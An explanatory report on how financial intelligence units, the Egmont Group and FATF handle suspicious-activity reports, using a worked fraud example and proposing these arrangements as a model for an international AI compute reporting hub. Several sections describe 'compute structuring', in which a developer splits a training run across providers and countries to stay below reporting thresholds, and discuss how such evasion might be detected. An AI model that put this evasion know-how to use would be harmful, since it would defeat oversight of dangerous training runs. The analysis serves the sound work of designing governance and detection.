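# Financial intelligence units and the Egmont Group as a model for an international AI compute reporting hub

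## What are financial intelligence units, and why compare them with AI reporting?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is a national agency that receives reports of suspicious financial activity from banks and other private firms, analyses them, and passes the results to authorities that can act on them, usually police or prosecutors. FIUs deal mainly with money laundering and terrorist financing. Because money crosses borders easily, they also exchange intelligence through the Egmont Group, an international network with 186 members as of July 2026.

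Some AI governance researchers have looked to these arrangements as a model for overseeing the development of powerful AI. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, which many developers rent from a small number of cloud companies. Those companies could report very large or suspicious computing jobs to a national authority, much as banks report suspicious payments. The national authorities could then compare reports through an international hub. No such hub exists as of December 2026.

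### Why private firms report to the state

Money laundering is the processing of criminal proceeds to hide where they came from. UNODC, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug profits with its takings, so that all of the money looks like income from meals. Criminals need some such step because, as FinCEN's *What is money laundering?* explains, illegal profits must at some point enter the legitimate financial system. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the FIU of the United States.)

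Banks can see criminal money entering the financial system, which the police mostly cannot. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2004), a handbook for governments setting up such an agency, traces the reporting duty to this imbalance. When countries began drawing up strategies against money laundering from the mid-1980s, they found that their law-enforcement agencies had limited access to the relevant financial information, which banks held under confidentiality rules. Governments therefore required banks to report suspicious activity. A firm with this legal duty is called a reporting entity. Most are typically banks, but many countries have extended the duty to casinos, lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies for others.

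A reporting entity must first carry out a know-your-customer check to establish who a customer is before serving them, because a report about an account in a false name would be of little use. The firm then monitors what the customer does and files a suspicious activity report if it suspects a crime. Recommendation 20 of the international standards, as the Egmont Group summarises it, requires a prompt report whenever a firm suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are criminal proceeds or have a link to terrorism. Some countries also require threshold reports, which depend only on the amount of money involved. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing about them seems suspicious.

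A legal duty to report was not enough to make most banks comply. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

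Countries set up the first FIUs in the early 1990s to read the reports that many firms were by then required to file. Reports go from the reporting entity to the FIU, and from there to the police or a prosecutor. Suppose a restaurant with forty seats deposits more cash each week than it could plausibly earn. Its bank cannot tell whether the cash comes from drugs or legitimate sales, but it can see the mismatch and file a report. If a different bank has already reported a company with the same owner, the FIU holds both reports and can connect them, which neither bank could have done.

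The FIU can also use information beyond the reports it receives. Under the international standard on FIUs, which the Caribbean regional body CFATF publishes as *Recommendation 29*, a unit should be able to ask reporting entities for more information and should have timely access to financial, administrative and police records. According to Transparency International France's *Connecting the Dots* (2026), FIUs often combine the reports with other financial and administrative data to identify possible crimes. The study also argues that they can uncover corruption that would otherwise be hard to find, because corrupt people ultimately depend on the financial system.

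### The network and the standard-setter

A national FIU faces the same difficulty as the bank when money crosses a border. If the restaurant owner moves the money to a company account abroad, the reports about that account go to another country's unit. The Egmont Group exists to address this problem. According to FinCEN's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units*, it began in 1995 as a small number of national agencies, then known as "financial disclosure units", that wanted to explore ways of cooperating. It had 94 members in 2004. The figure of 186 comes from the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs' Statement* (2026), which records the admission of units from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda.

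The Egmont Group has strict rules about who can join. It gives its members a secure channel for communicating with each other, trains their staff, and publishes descriptions of common laundering methods and warning signs. Banks report to their national FIU rather than to the group, and the national units then exchange intelligence with each other. So an AI reporting hub need not be a central database that receives every company's records.

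The rules that countries must write into their own laws come from a separate intergovernmental organisation, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering. According to its thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), it was created because drug profits disappeared into the financial system as soon as they crossed a border, and no country could deal with that alone. The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, founded the FATF in 1989 with 16 members. Within a year the members had agreed on forty recommendations, and in 1991 they began monitoring their own compliance. The FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. It now has 40 members, according to the Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, and nine regional bodies extend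 its reach to about 205 jurisdictions.

Unlike the Egmont Group, the FATF can press countries to meet its standards by publishing lists of jurisdictions with serious failings and calling on its members to apply extra checks to customers from those places. These checks can make ordinary banking slower and more expensive for firms in the listed countries.

Several countries had FIUs by the early 1990s, and by 1995 the units had formed their network because they needed to talk to each other. The IMF and World Bank note that the FATF, which sets the international standards, did not explicitly address FIUs in its recommendations until 2003.

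### Computing power and the firms that rent it out

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP. A training run is the computation, continuous or in stages, that produces a model. Training runs for the most advanced models use data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

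Few developers can afford to build such facilities, so many rent computing power from firms called compute providers, usually cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these firms can serve as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and cites banks as a precedent. Governments have banks report suspected money laundering rather than rely on launderers to report themselves. The alternative for AI is to rely on developers to report on themselves, but the paper notes that they have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing.

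Two features make a cloud company resemble a bank here. It has a commercial relationship with its customer, with a contract and a source of payment, and a know-your-customer check could build on that by requiring the names of directors and ultimate owners. It also measures what the customer uses, because it has to send a bill. Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, and Egan and Heim observe that a provider can convert those hours into total operations:

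*total operations = number of chips × running time in seconds × operations per chip per second*

If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the job comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental time exactly. The sustained speed depends on how heavily the customer uses the chips, so the provider has to estimate it or use the chip's maximum speed as an upper bound. The provider can do all of this without seeing the customer's code or data.

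It is harder to establish what the computing is for. Running a finished model for many users takes a great deal of compute, as training does, and Egan and Heim warn that providers may struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. Some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that they cannot inspect the customer's data. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic. They think providers already hold enough technical information, for instance on how a customer uses the hardware, to probably tell large-scale training from other work. Even then, a provider would have a record of the amount of compute but would have to infer its purpose, much as a bank that sees a payment has to guess the reason for it.

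The two industries differ greatly in size. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less, since only a handful of providers and customers operate at the relevant scale. A more serious difference is that some of the largest AI developers own their data centres, so no outside compute provider can report on them to the state. Heim and colleagues would put these companies under the same obligations, but the companies would then be reporting on themselves and might have reason to hide something.

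### A training run that nobody sees whole

Governments might want compute reports for several reasons, but enforcing an agreed limit is the one that calls for an international hub. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out terms on which states could restrict the most dangerous development, and lists the possible leak of sensitive information through verification as a drawback. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), Fauchet describes a more recent proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common limits to what their systems can do. Fauchet wants a global agreement instead of a voluntary one, and leaves open whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. Compute reports would measure capability only indirectly, since a better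 training method can produce a more capable system with the same number of operations.

An AI developer who wanted to break a compute limit could copy a tactic that bank customers have used to avoid being reported. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began to split their money into smaller sums and spread them over several days or several banks. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself under US law. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for the AI equivalent, in which a developer divides one training run into smaller jobs and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers.

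Suppose that states agree on a limit of 10²⁶ operations for any training run, and that providers must report any customer who reaches that figure. A developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and divides it equally among six providers in four countries, using a different company name with each. Each provider handles only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and reports nothing. Lowering the reporting threshold to 2 × 10²⁵ would produce six reports. But if no country hosts more than two of the providers, no national authority can count more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it works out that the company names belong to the same developer. Only someone who can compare the reports from all four countries, and recognise that they concern the same developer, will find the breach. The lower threshold would also catch more customers who are doing nothing wrong.

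Splitting a training run in this way is becoming more feasible. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly, so developers have put them in the same building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model on a share of the data and reconcile the copies only occasionally. Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024, whose sites synchronised once every 38 minutes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have used decentralised methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents. These models are small compared with the leading systems, but a developer with accounts at a few large data centres would face an easier engineering problem than one linking scattered machines over ordinary connections.

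A single provider could look for signs of such a scheme in how much data a customer's machines send out and where they send it. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless providers share information with each other, and add that a developer could disguise the pattern by synchronising less often. However, Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Within one country, a public authority that received reports from all providers would avoid this problem, as an FIU does for banks. Authorities in different countries would still need a way to share information with each other.

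*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the view of a sceptic named Mueller that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computing infrastructure. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical position, and accepts that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. That would limit a reporting hub, which can combine only the information that someone notices and reports.

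The international part of the scheme so far consists of proposals. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount of training compute among the things a verification system might check, and describes that system as something still to be developed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that data centres file usage reports under national law and that an International AI Agency monitor the national regimes. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, were still urging governments to start building a global agency.

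The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. An exchange of reports between those two governments alone would therefore cover most of the relevant hardware, while a network of many smaller countries without them would cover very little.

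## How does a financial intelligence unit turn a report into intelligence?

In a suspicious activity report, one firm explains why it finds one customer's behaviour odd. The police can seldom act on that alone. Recommendation 29, the FATF standard on FIUs, divides the national unit's work into receipt, analysis and dissemination, and an interpretative note sets out each function in detail. The Egmont Group (2025) reprints the note in its Charter, where it binds every member unit.

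A hypothetical company in country A is four months old and has told its bank that it sells garden furniture online. Over six weeks, 600 private individuals each pay about €200 into its account, €120,000 in all. Every three or four days, the company sends most of the balance to an account in country B, making 12 transfers of €9,500 that total €114,000. An honest shop with a foreign supplier would produce much the same pattern as a fraud in which the furniture does not exist and the organisers want the money out of the country before anyone complains.

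### Why the bank reports

The bank's monitoring software flags the account because money leaves it almost as fast as it arrives. An employee then finds that the company pays no wages and no delivery firm. This is enough for a report, because Recommendation 20 requires one as soon as a firm has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The bank does not have to identify the crime behind the payments. An accountant who helped set up the company might also have had to report it under Recommendation 23.

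However, a bank owes its customers confidentiality, and it could be sued or even prosecuted for disclosing their affairs without legal protection. Recommendation 21 in the FATF (2012) standards therefore requires countries to protect a firm and its staff from civil and criminal liability when they report a suspicion in good faith. The protection applies even if they did not know what the crime was, or if no crime took place. Without it, a cautious bank would wait for proof, and in the furniture case the money would be gone by then.

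The same recommendation forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, an offence known as tipping off. A warned customer could empty the account and destroy records before the police arrived. Bank staff can ask the company for invoices, as they might ask any business customer, but if they delay a payment they cannot explain why. The ban also complicates work within large banking groups, where a branch in one country may need to know that a branch in another has doubts about a shared customer. In 2017 the FATF revised Recommendation 21 to clarify how the ban fits with its rules on sharing information within a group.

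### Suspicion reports and threshold reports

The interpretative note requires every FIU to receive reports of suspicion. National law may add threshold reports, for instance on cash transactions or wire transfers above a fixed amount. In the United States, threshold reports far outnumber reports of suspicion. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000 in the year to September 2025.

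A threshold report requires no judgement, so the bank's computers can produce it automatically, and a bank that fails to file one cannot defend itself by saying that nothing looked suspicious. But a customer can avoid being reported this way by keeping each payment below the limit, which is called structuring. If country A requires banks to report any foreign transfer of €10,000 or more, the furniture company's transfers of €9,500 will not trigger a report, and only a member of staff who becomes suspicious can bring the account to the unit's attention.

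Threshold reports are more useful once an investigation has begun. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, value cash reports as concrete records of transactions that can serve as evidence in court. The reports they use usually involve modest sums, with medians of roughly $12,000 to $12,500. According to FinCEN, 89.3% of their investigations that began with a report to the agency in fiscal 2025 started from a suspicious activity report and only 9.2% from a cash report, although banks file over four times as many cash reports. Yet two thirds of all the investigations they opened had a main subject who appeared in a cash report.

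A developer who splits up a training run to stay below a compute threshold does the same as the furniture company. A duty to report suspicious computing might catch that developer if a cloud company's staff knew what suspicious computing looks like. Bank staff have had decades of practice, and FIUs help them a good deal.

### Analysing one case

The report on the furniture company now reaches country A's FIU. Under the interpretative note, analysts should consider everything the unit receives, but they may concentrate on selected reports, depending on how many come in and what they contain. The note encourages units to use software to find links between reports, but adds that software cannot fully replace human judgement.

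The analyst starts with what the note calls operational analysis, which means identifying particular people and assets, following the money, and establishing how they connect to a possible crime. The analyst searches the unit's database for the company, its director, and the phone number and address on the bank's file, and finds two older reports. One came three weeks ago from a different bank and concerns another young company with the same director. Neither bank knew about the other's customer. The other is a threshold report from last year, when the director deposited €14,000 in cash, and nobody had reason to read it at the time.

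The analyst can then use the unit's power to ask the bank for more information. The note specifically mentions records that firms must keep anyway, such as proof of a customer's identity. In this case the bank sends a copy of the director's passport, the names of the 600 people who paid, and the details of the account in country B. It also sends the internet addresses used to log in to the account, most of which are abroad.

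None of this shows whether the furniture exists. To find out, the analyst needs information that no bank has. The unit can consult other authorities' records, and the note also includes public sources and, where appropriate, data that companies sell. Customs records show that the company has never imported anything. The police have 40 complaints, each for about €200, from people who ordered garden chairs and received nothing. Local officers had filed them separately as minor disputes. Together with the bank's records, this information makes a strong case for fraud.

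A unit can also look for accounts at firms that have not reported anything. The United States does this under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A law-enforcement agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism gives names to FinCEN, which sends them to financial institutions to check against their customers. In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects went to nearly 13,900 institutions and produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. An investigator who relied on reports alone might have missed many of those accounts, since a bank may have no reason to suspect a customer whose dealings with it look ordinary.

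### Analysing many cases at once

In strategic analysis, the unit looks for methods and trends across many reports. Governments can use the results to decide which threats deserve most attention. Country A's unit might find 30 reports from the past year about new online shops that send their takings to country B, and warn all the banks about such shops.

A recent US example shows why pooling reports matters. FinCEN reviewed 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 to study the financing of human smuggling, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*. Banks and similar deposit-takers filed only about 3% of the reports, but those accounted for about 61% of the money. An analyst who had only the banks' reports would therefore have missed most of the incidents. Different kinds of institution also noticed different warning signs, including heavy use of cash,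 senders who had no verifiable relationship with the people they paid, and travel agencies that might have been moving migrants.

In another study, FinCEN used reports filed by US institutions to trace about $9 billion in 2024 to suspected Iranian "shadow banking", according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. Shadow banking networks move money outside normal supervision. Both totals count money that firms found suspicious, and courts have not established that all of it was criminal.

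FinCEN publishes its findings partly so that firms can adjust their monitoring. In fiscal 2025 its notices and analyses covered subjects from Chinese money-laundering networks to deepfake fraud. A bank that reads about a method can look for it among its own customers and file better reports. An agency for compute reports would start without past cases to draw on. The first reports it received would probably be poor, because nobody has yet seen enough illicit training runs to describe the typical signs.

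### Passing on the result

Country A's analyst writes up the furniture case and sends it to the fraud police. Under the interpretative note, units should be selective, so that the authorities who receive their work can focus on the cases that matter. A unit may share information on its own initiative or because the police have asked, but either way it decides whether to analyse the matter and what to release. It must send the information through secure channels. In many countries the police must then obtain the bank's records again under their own legal powers before using them at trial, because the unit supplies intelligence, not evidence.

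A unit can be selective about which reports it sends to terrorism investigators. In the year to March 2025, the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) received 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) and sent 1,101, roughly one in 800, to the counter-terrorism police, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

FinCEN leaves much more of the selection to other agencies. It supplied about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other customers in fiscal 2025, and it also lets 464 federal, state and local agencies search the database themselves. It counts 2.5 million searches with its own search tool and another 61 million by federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems. Investigators do much of the reading locally. In 94 federal court districts, the IRS takes part in teams that meet regularly to review the reports and pass promising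 leads to the appropriate agency.

Direct access lets thousands of investigators use the reports, and they have local knowledge that a small central staff could not match. It also exposes the affairs of many customers who have done nothing wrong. Exposure would matter even more for compute reports, which would describe the projects of a few AI developers whose competitors would pay well for the information.

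### Between the bank and the police

Many countries have banks report to an FIU instead of directly to the police. *Financial Intelligence Units or data black holes?* (2024), a book chapter, gives two reasons. The police would struggle with the enormous number of reports, which vary widely in scope and quality, and in some countries people doubted that the police would handle them with sensitivity or good judgment. An FIU acts as a buffer. A bank can report a customer on fairly thin grounds, knowing that the FIU will check the suspicion before the police see it, and the police are less likely to visit an innocent shop whose cash flow looks strange.

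The same chapter distinguishes four models of FIU. In the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025*, 139 member units say which of them they follow.

| Model | How the unit works | Units in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | A central agency, separate from police and courts, that processes reports and passes on the results | 102 |
| Law enforcement | Part of a police force or similar body | 18 |
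| Judicial | Has judicial powers, for example to freeze accounts, order searches and question suspects | 2 |
| Hybrid | Combines two of these models | 17 |

Nearly three quarters of the units are therefore administrative, the model that keeps banks and police furthest apart. A unit's model is a poorer guide to its powers than one might expect. Of the 139 units, 97 can postpone or suspend a transaction, and at least 60 of those must be administrative, since only 37 units are not. Fewer units, 58, can freeze funds, and only 22 conduct criminal investigations or prosecutions. Half of the units also supervise the firms that report to them.

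A buffer has drawbacks. It adds a step when money may be moving quickly, and an administrative unit has to persuade the police to take up a case they did not start. The bank often hears nothing more after filing a report, which *Financial Intelligence Units or data black holes?* compares to dropping a stone down a well and never hearing it land.

The chapter also doubts that units run by police officers can be truly independent. The interpretative note does allow a country to put its FIU inside another authority, as long as the unit's core functions stay distinct and it decides for itself what to analyse and forward. The Egmont Group has since added more detailed tests of independence for its members. The choice of host would be at least as delicate for compute reports, because a cloud company with customers around the world might not want to be seen sending their records to a national security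 agency.

### FinCEN and the UK unit

FinCEN is a bureau of the US Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* dates its creation to 1990. FinCEN is both an FIU and a regulator. It writes the detailed reporting rules under the Bank Secrecy Act and punishes firms that break them. In fiscal 2025 it imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on firms including TD Bank.

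FinCEN has a small staff for these tasks. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* lists the equivalent of 259 full-time employees in fiscal 2025, with 273 planned for 2026 and 314 requested for 2027. The American Banker opinion piece *Fincen's failure to write whistleblower rules damages its mission* puts the actual headcount at 244 in November 2025. Firms sent FinCEN nearly 29 million reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, or about 110,000 for each full-time post. Many employees are not analysts, and the whole staff together could read only a small part of those reports.

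FinCEN's budget plan for 2026 included two AI tools. One, "FinChat", answers staff members' questions from the reports. The other would let outside users search the written part of suspicious activity reports by meaning as well as by keyword. Some 335,000 firms and other filers send reports to FinCEN, but FinCEN (2025) found that ten of them had filed about 45% of all suspicious activity reports in the previous fiscal year.

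Regulation Tomorrow's *UKFIU publishes best practice guidance regarding SARs regime* (2025) describes the UKFIU as an independent unit within the National Crime Agency, which leads the British fight against serious and organised crime. The banking sector submits about 85% of the reports the unit receives, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026).

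The British unit, the UKFIU, has long been short of staff. In a follow-up to its 2018 evaluation of the UK, the FATF still found the unit significantly understaffed, according to the Money Laundering Bulletin's *UK FIU staff shortfall persists beyond 15 years*. The government has since raised money through a levy on firms covered by money-laundering rules. In 2023/24, £6 million of it paid for 100 staff, shared between the UKFIU and regional organised crime police units, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *The first Economic Crime Levy report* (2025). In August 2026 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think-tank, still counted the UKFIU among the most serious structural weaknesses in the country's defences against economic crime, according to Global Government Finance's *UK Financial Intelligence Unit faces criticism ahead of 2027 FATF evaluation* (2026).

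### Asking before the money moves

The UK's FIU, the UKFIU, can intervene before a payment goes through. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that transfers money it suspects comes from crime may itself commit a money-laundering offence. To avoid this, the bank can describe the planned transaction in its report and ask the UKFIU for consent. This request is known as a DAML, short for "defence against money laundering", because consent gives the firm a defence if the money turns out to be criminal. A firm that goes ahead without consent has no such defence, according to *UKFIU annual report shows denied DAML requests up 59%*, by the compliance consultancy Neopay.

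While it waits, the bank holds the payment and must not tip off the customer. It may proceed if the UKFIU does not refuse within seven working days. If the unit refuses, the bank must normally hold the money for up to 31 more days, which gives the police time to ask a court to freeze the account. A court can extend this period.

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Booklet March 2026* (2026) describes a case in which two groups stole more than £300,000 by disguising transfers for their own benefit as charity spending. The UKFIU refused a request for consent, which gave the police time to freeze accounts holding just over £10,000. The investigation led to convictions and prison sentences.

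Firms made 57,666 requests for consent in 2024–25, about one for every 15 reports. Some sectors ask much more often than others. In the National Crime Agency's figures for its new reporting system, solicitors asked for consent in 1,286 of their 2,189 reports and universities in 218 of 348, but fully licensed banks asked in 5% of theirs. A solicitor or a university often has one large payment to accept or refuse, such as the price of a house or a year's fees, while a bank may spot a pattern only after the money has left.

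The procedure can also overwhelm a unit with trivial requests. The UK had about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Parliament and the government have since raised the value below which firms need no consent from £250 to £1,000, and in July 2025 to £3,000. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* concludes that the first increase
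directed requests to where they have more effect, since refusals rose while requests fell. The authorities then denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million in 2024–25, 59% more than in the previous year. Higher thresholds may not explain the whole rise, because the levy had also paid for nearly 400 additional investigators and other specialists across British law enforcement.

The United States has no general equivalent of this consent procedure. A US bank that reports a suspicious payment usually decides for itself whether to carry it out. A consent procedure for compute would require a provider to get the authority's permission before starting a very large job. The authority might not need to decide in advance, though. A payment can leave the country in seconds, but a major training run takes weeks or months, so a provider could still halt it after a report.

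### Where the domestic trail ends

Suppose country A's FIU is one of the 97 that can suspend a transaction. It blocks the furniture company's thirteenth transfer, and the police freeze what is left in the account, which is €6,000 from the first six weeks and a few thousand more from later orders. They also question the director, who is a student. Someone the student met online paid €300 to use the student's name and passport, and has controlled both companies' accounts since.

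The 12 earlier transfers are harder to investigate. The bank's payment records give the number of the account in country B and the name of the company that holds it, but not who opened the account or whether the €114,000 is still there. The money may have been withdrawn in cash or sent to a third country within the hour. Country A's unit can demand records from banks at home, but not from a bank in country B. That bank may have filed its own report on the account, but the report would be in the database of country B's FIU, which the analyst in country A cannot search.

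## How do units in different countries exchange information through the Egmont Group?

The analyst in country A can ask country B's FIU about the account, since both units belong to the Egmont Group. The two national units do all the analysis. The group does not investigate, and its secretariat gives members administrative and technical support.

The group does not appear to hold a central store of members' reports either. In 2024 it looked for a company to build software to compare members' records, and its *Request for Proposals* specified that all original data must stay in the database it came from. At the time, units exchanged information mostly through messages similar to email. A report that a bank files in country B therefore stays with country B's FIU unless that unit decides to share it.

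A unit can request information from a unit in another country, or it can send useful information without being asked, which is called a spontaneous disclosure. According to the Egmont Group, members sent each other 22,625 requests in 2024. Some requests concerned one or two people or companies, and others more than 50. Members also sent 106,736 spontaneous disclosures, but this total overstates the traffic between FIUs because it includes disclosures to other foreign authorities, such as police forces. Both figures come from an annual survey that not every member answers. In the same survey, units counted 22.6 million suspicious activity reports, or about a thousand for every request they sent abroad.

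### Rules that come with membership

Units exchange information under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which the heads of the member units first approved in 2013 and last revised in July 2025. The Principles bind members, and a unit that seriously breaks them can face the group's compliance procedure, but most of the rules only set out what units "should" do.

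However, the EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) calls such principles non-binding in its *Final Report* (2026) on exchanges between European FIUs. Both descriptions are accurate, because a unit accepts the Principles when it joins the group, but they are not law and cannot override the statutes of the unit's own country.

The FATF's standards give the Principles some extra force. Recommendation 40, which covers cooperation outside formal treaty procedures, requires countries to ensure that their FIUs, police forces and other authorities can help foreign counterparts quickly, both on request and spontaneously. The Principles turn this general duty into working rules for FIUs. Under the FATF's note on FIUs, quoted in the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2023), countries should also ensure that their unit takes account of the Principles and applies to join the group.

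### Writing the request

Country A's analyst first has to decide whether a request is worth sending. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a guide for FIUs from the Egmont Group, the FATF, UNODC and the international police organisation INTERPOL, advises against asking abroad about every report that has a foreign element. A unit should first make a preliminary assessment and have reason to think the answer will help. The furniture case easily meets this standard, because €114,000 went to one known account and 40 customers have complained to the police.

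The request gives the account number, the name of the company that holds it, and the date and amount of each of the 12 transfers. It also describes the suspected fraud and explains that country A wants to trace the money and identify whoever controls the account. The Principles require the requesting unit to give its reason and, as far as possible, the purpose for which it will use the answer. Country B's unit needs this information to judge whether it can lawfully reply, and the stated purpose limits what country A may do with the reply.

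The analyst should also request only what is necessary and proportionate. In this case, the analyst wants to know who opened the account, who can draw on it, and where the money has gone over the past three months, and would have to justify asking for ten years of records. The analyst may not send the same questions to every member of the group in the hope that one has heard of the organisers, because a unit that writes to several others at once must explain how the case involves each of those countries.

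Some of the money may still be in the account, so the analyst marks the request as urgent, gives the reason, and asks country B to block further withdrawals. Many FIUs have no power to do this. The Principles therefore encourage the requesting unit to check its counterpart's powers beforehand in the Egmont Biennial Census, a survey of what each member can do. They also discourage urgent requests for information that the country's police have already sought through their own channels.

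### Country B's answer

Country B's analyst first searches the unit's own database and finds that the bank reported the account two weeks ago. The account belongs to a company that receives large sums from countries A and D and seems to have no business activity. The analyst then asks the bank for its records. Under the Principles, a unit should make such inquiries for a foreign counterpart and share whatever it could have obtained for a case of its own.

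Country A receives a first reply after three days. The account has received €190,000, including the €114,000 from country A. Of this, €110,000 has gone on to country C and someone has withdrawn €40,000 in cash. The remaining €40,000 is still in the account, and country B's unit has suspended all payments from it. According to the bank's file, Daniel Weber, born on 3 May 1990, controls the account.

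Less urgent requests can take much longer. The Principles encourage units to give at least an interim answer, which may be partial or negative, within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The furniture company took in €120,000 and sent nearly all of it abroad in roughly that time. According to the *International Co-operation on Money Laundering Detection, Investigation, and Prosecution Handbook* (FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC, 2025), which draws on responses from 106 jurisdictions, payments can take seconds or minutes, while exchanges between authorities can take days, weeks or months. Criminals spread their affairs over several countries to exploit the delay. An answer after six weeks might still be in time for a large training run.

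Country B helps partly because it expects country A to do the same one day. In the handbook, reciprocity between FIUs means that each can obtain similar information and does share it. This puts some units at a disadvantage because FIUs differ widely in the records they can get, and a unit with weak legal powers may be unable to reciprocate even if its staff are willing.

A unit may refuse to help a counterpart that does not reciprocate, but the Principles rule out several other reasons for refusing. They deal separately with refusals to let the counterpart pass on the information it receives.

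| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| A unit may refuse to give information if | the requesting unit cannot protect it, does not reciprocate, or repeatedly cooperates badly |
| A unit should not refuse to give information because | the request also involves tax; the law binds banks to secrecy (legal privilege is an exception); an investigation is under way in its own country, unless helping would impede it; or the requesting unit is of a different type, for example a police unit |
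| A unit may refuse to let the other unit pass information on if | its money-laundering laws do not cover such use, a criminal investigation might suffer, the harm to a person's or its own state's legitimate interests would plainly outweigh the benefit, or its national law forbids this on a point of basic principle |

The rule about bank secrecy is probably the most important of these, because almost everything an FIU receives from a bank is confidential. Without this rule, a country could join the network and then lawfully decline nearly every request. The reference to the state's own interests leaves more room for refusal. Few governments would invoke it to protect a fraudulent shop, but they might well do so to protect one of their leading AI developers. Under the Principles, a unit that refuses a request has only to make every effort to explain why.

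### Who may see the answer

Country A's analyst wants to give the reply to the fraud police and a prosecutor. That requires country B's prior consent, because a receiving FIU may pass information on, or use it for a new purpose, only if the sending FIU agrees. The analyst named both authorities in the request and country B did not object, so a rule that members adopted in 2022 allows country A to assume consent. To withhold consent, a unit must refuse explicitly and explain why.

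The assumption covers only the authorities that the request names. If country A's tax office later wanted to use the records to send Weber a tax bill, the unit would have to ask country B again. In some countries, other agencies can search the FIU's database directly, as hundreds can in the United States. The 2025 revision also requires units in these countries to store foreign information so that other agencies can access it only as far as the sender's consent allows.

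Country B's analyst has meanwhile noticed the payments from country D. Country D's FIU has not asked about them and may not know about the account, so country B sends it a spontaneous disclosure. This can include what country B's own bank reported. But country B knows about the 40 complaints only from country A's request, so it needs country A's consent before mentioning them. Country D does not have to reply, but if the disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, country D should try to tell country B how useful the information was.

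States can also volunteer information under the UN conventions against organised crime and corruption. The receiving state must generally keep it confidential but may disclose it in court if it helps to clear a defendant, according to the handbook by the FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC. In the furniture case, bank records showing that someone else controlled the account in country B might help the student who lent out their name and passport.

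### From intelligence to evidence

Country A's prosecutor now knows who appears to be behind the account, but usually cannot prove it in court with the FIU's reply, which only summarises what a bank suspected and how an analyst interpreted it. A court needs the underlying records, along with evidence of who produced them and whether the authorities obtained them lawfully. Country B may also have supplied the information for intelligence purposes only, and Country A would then need further permission to use it at trial.

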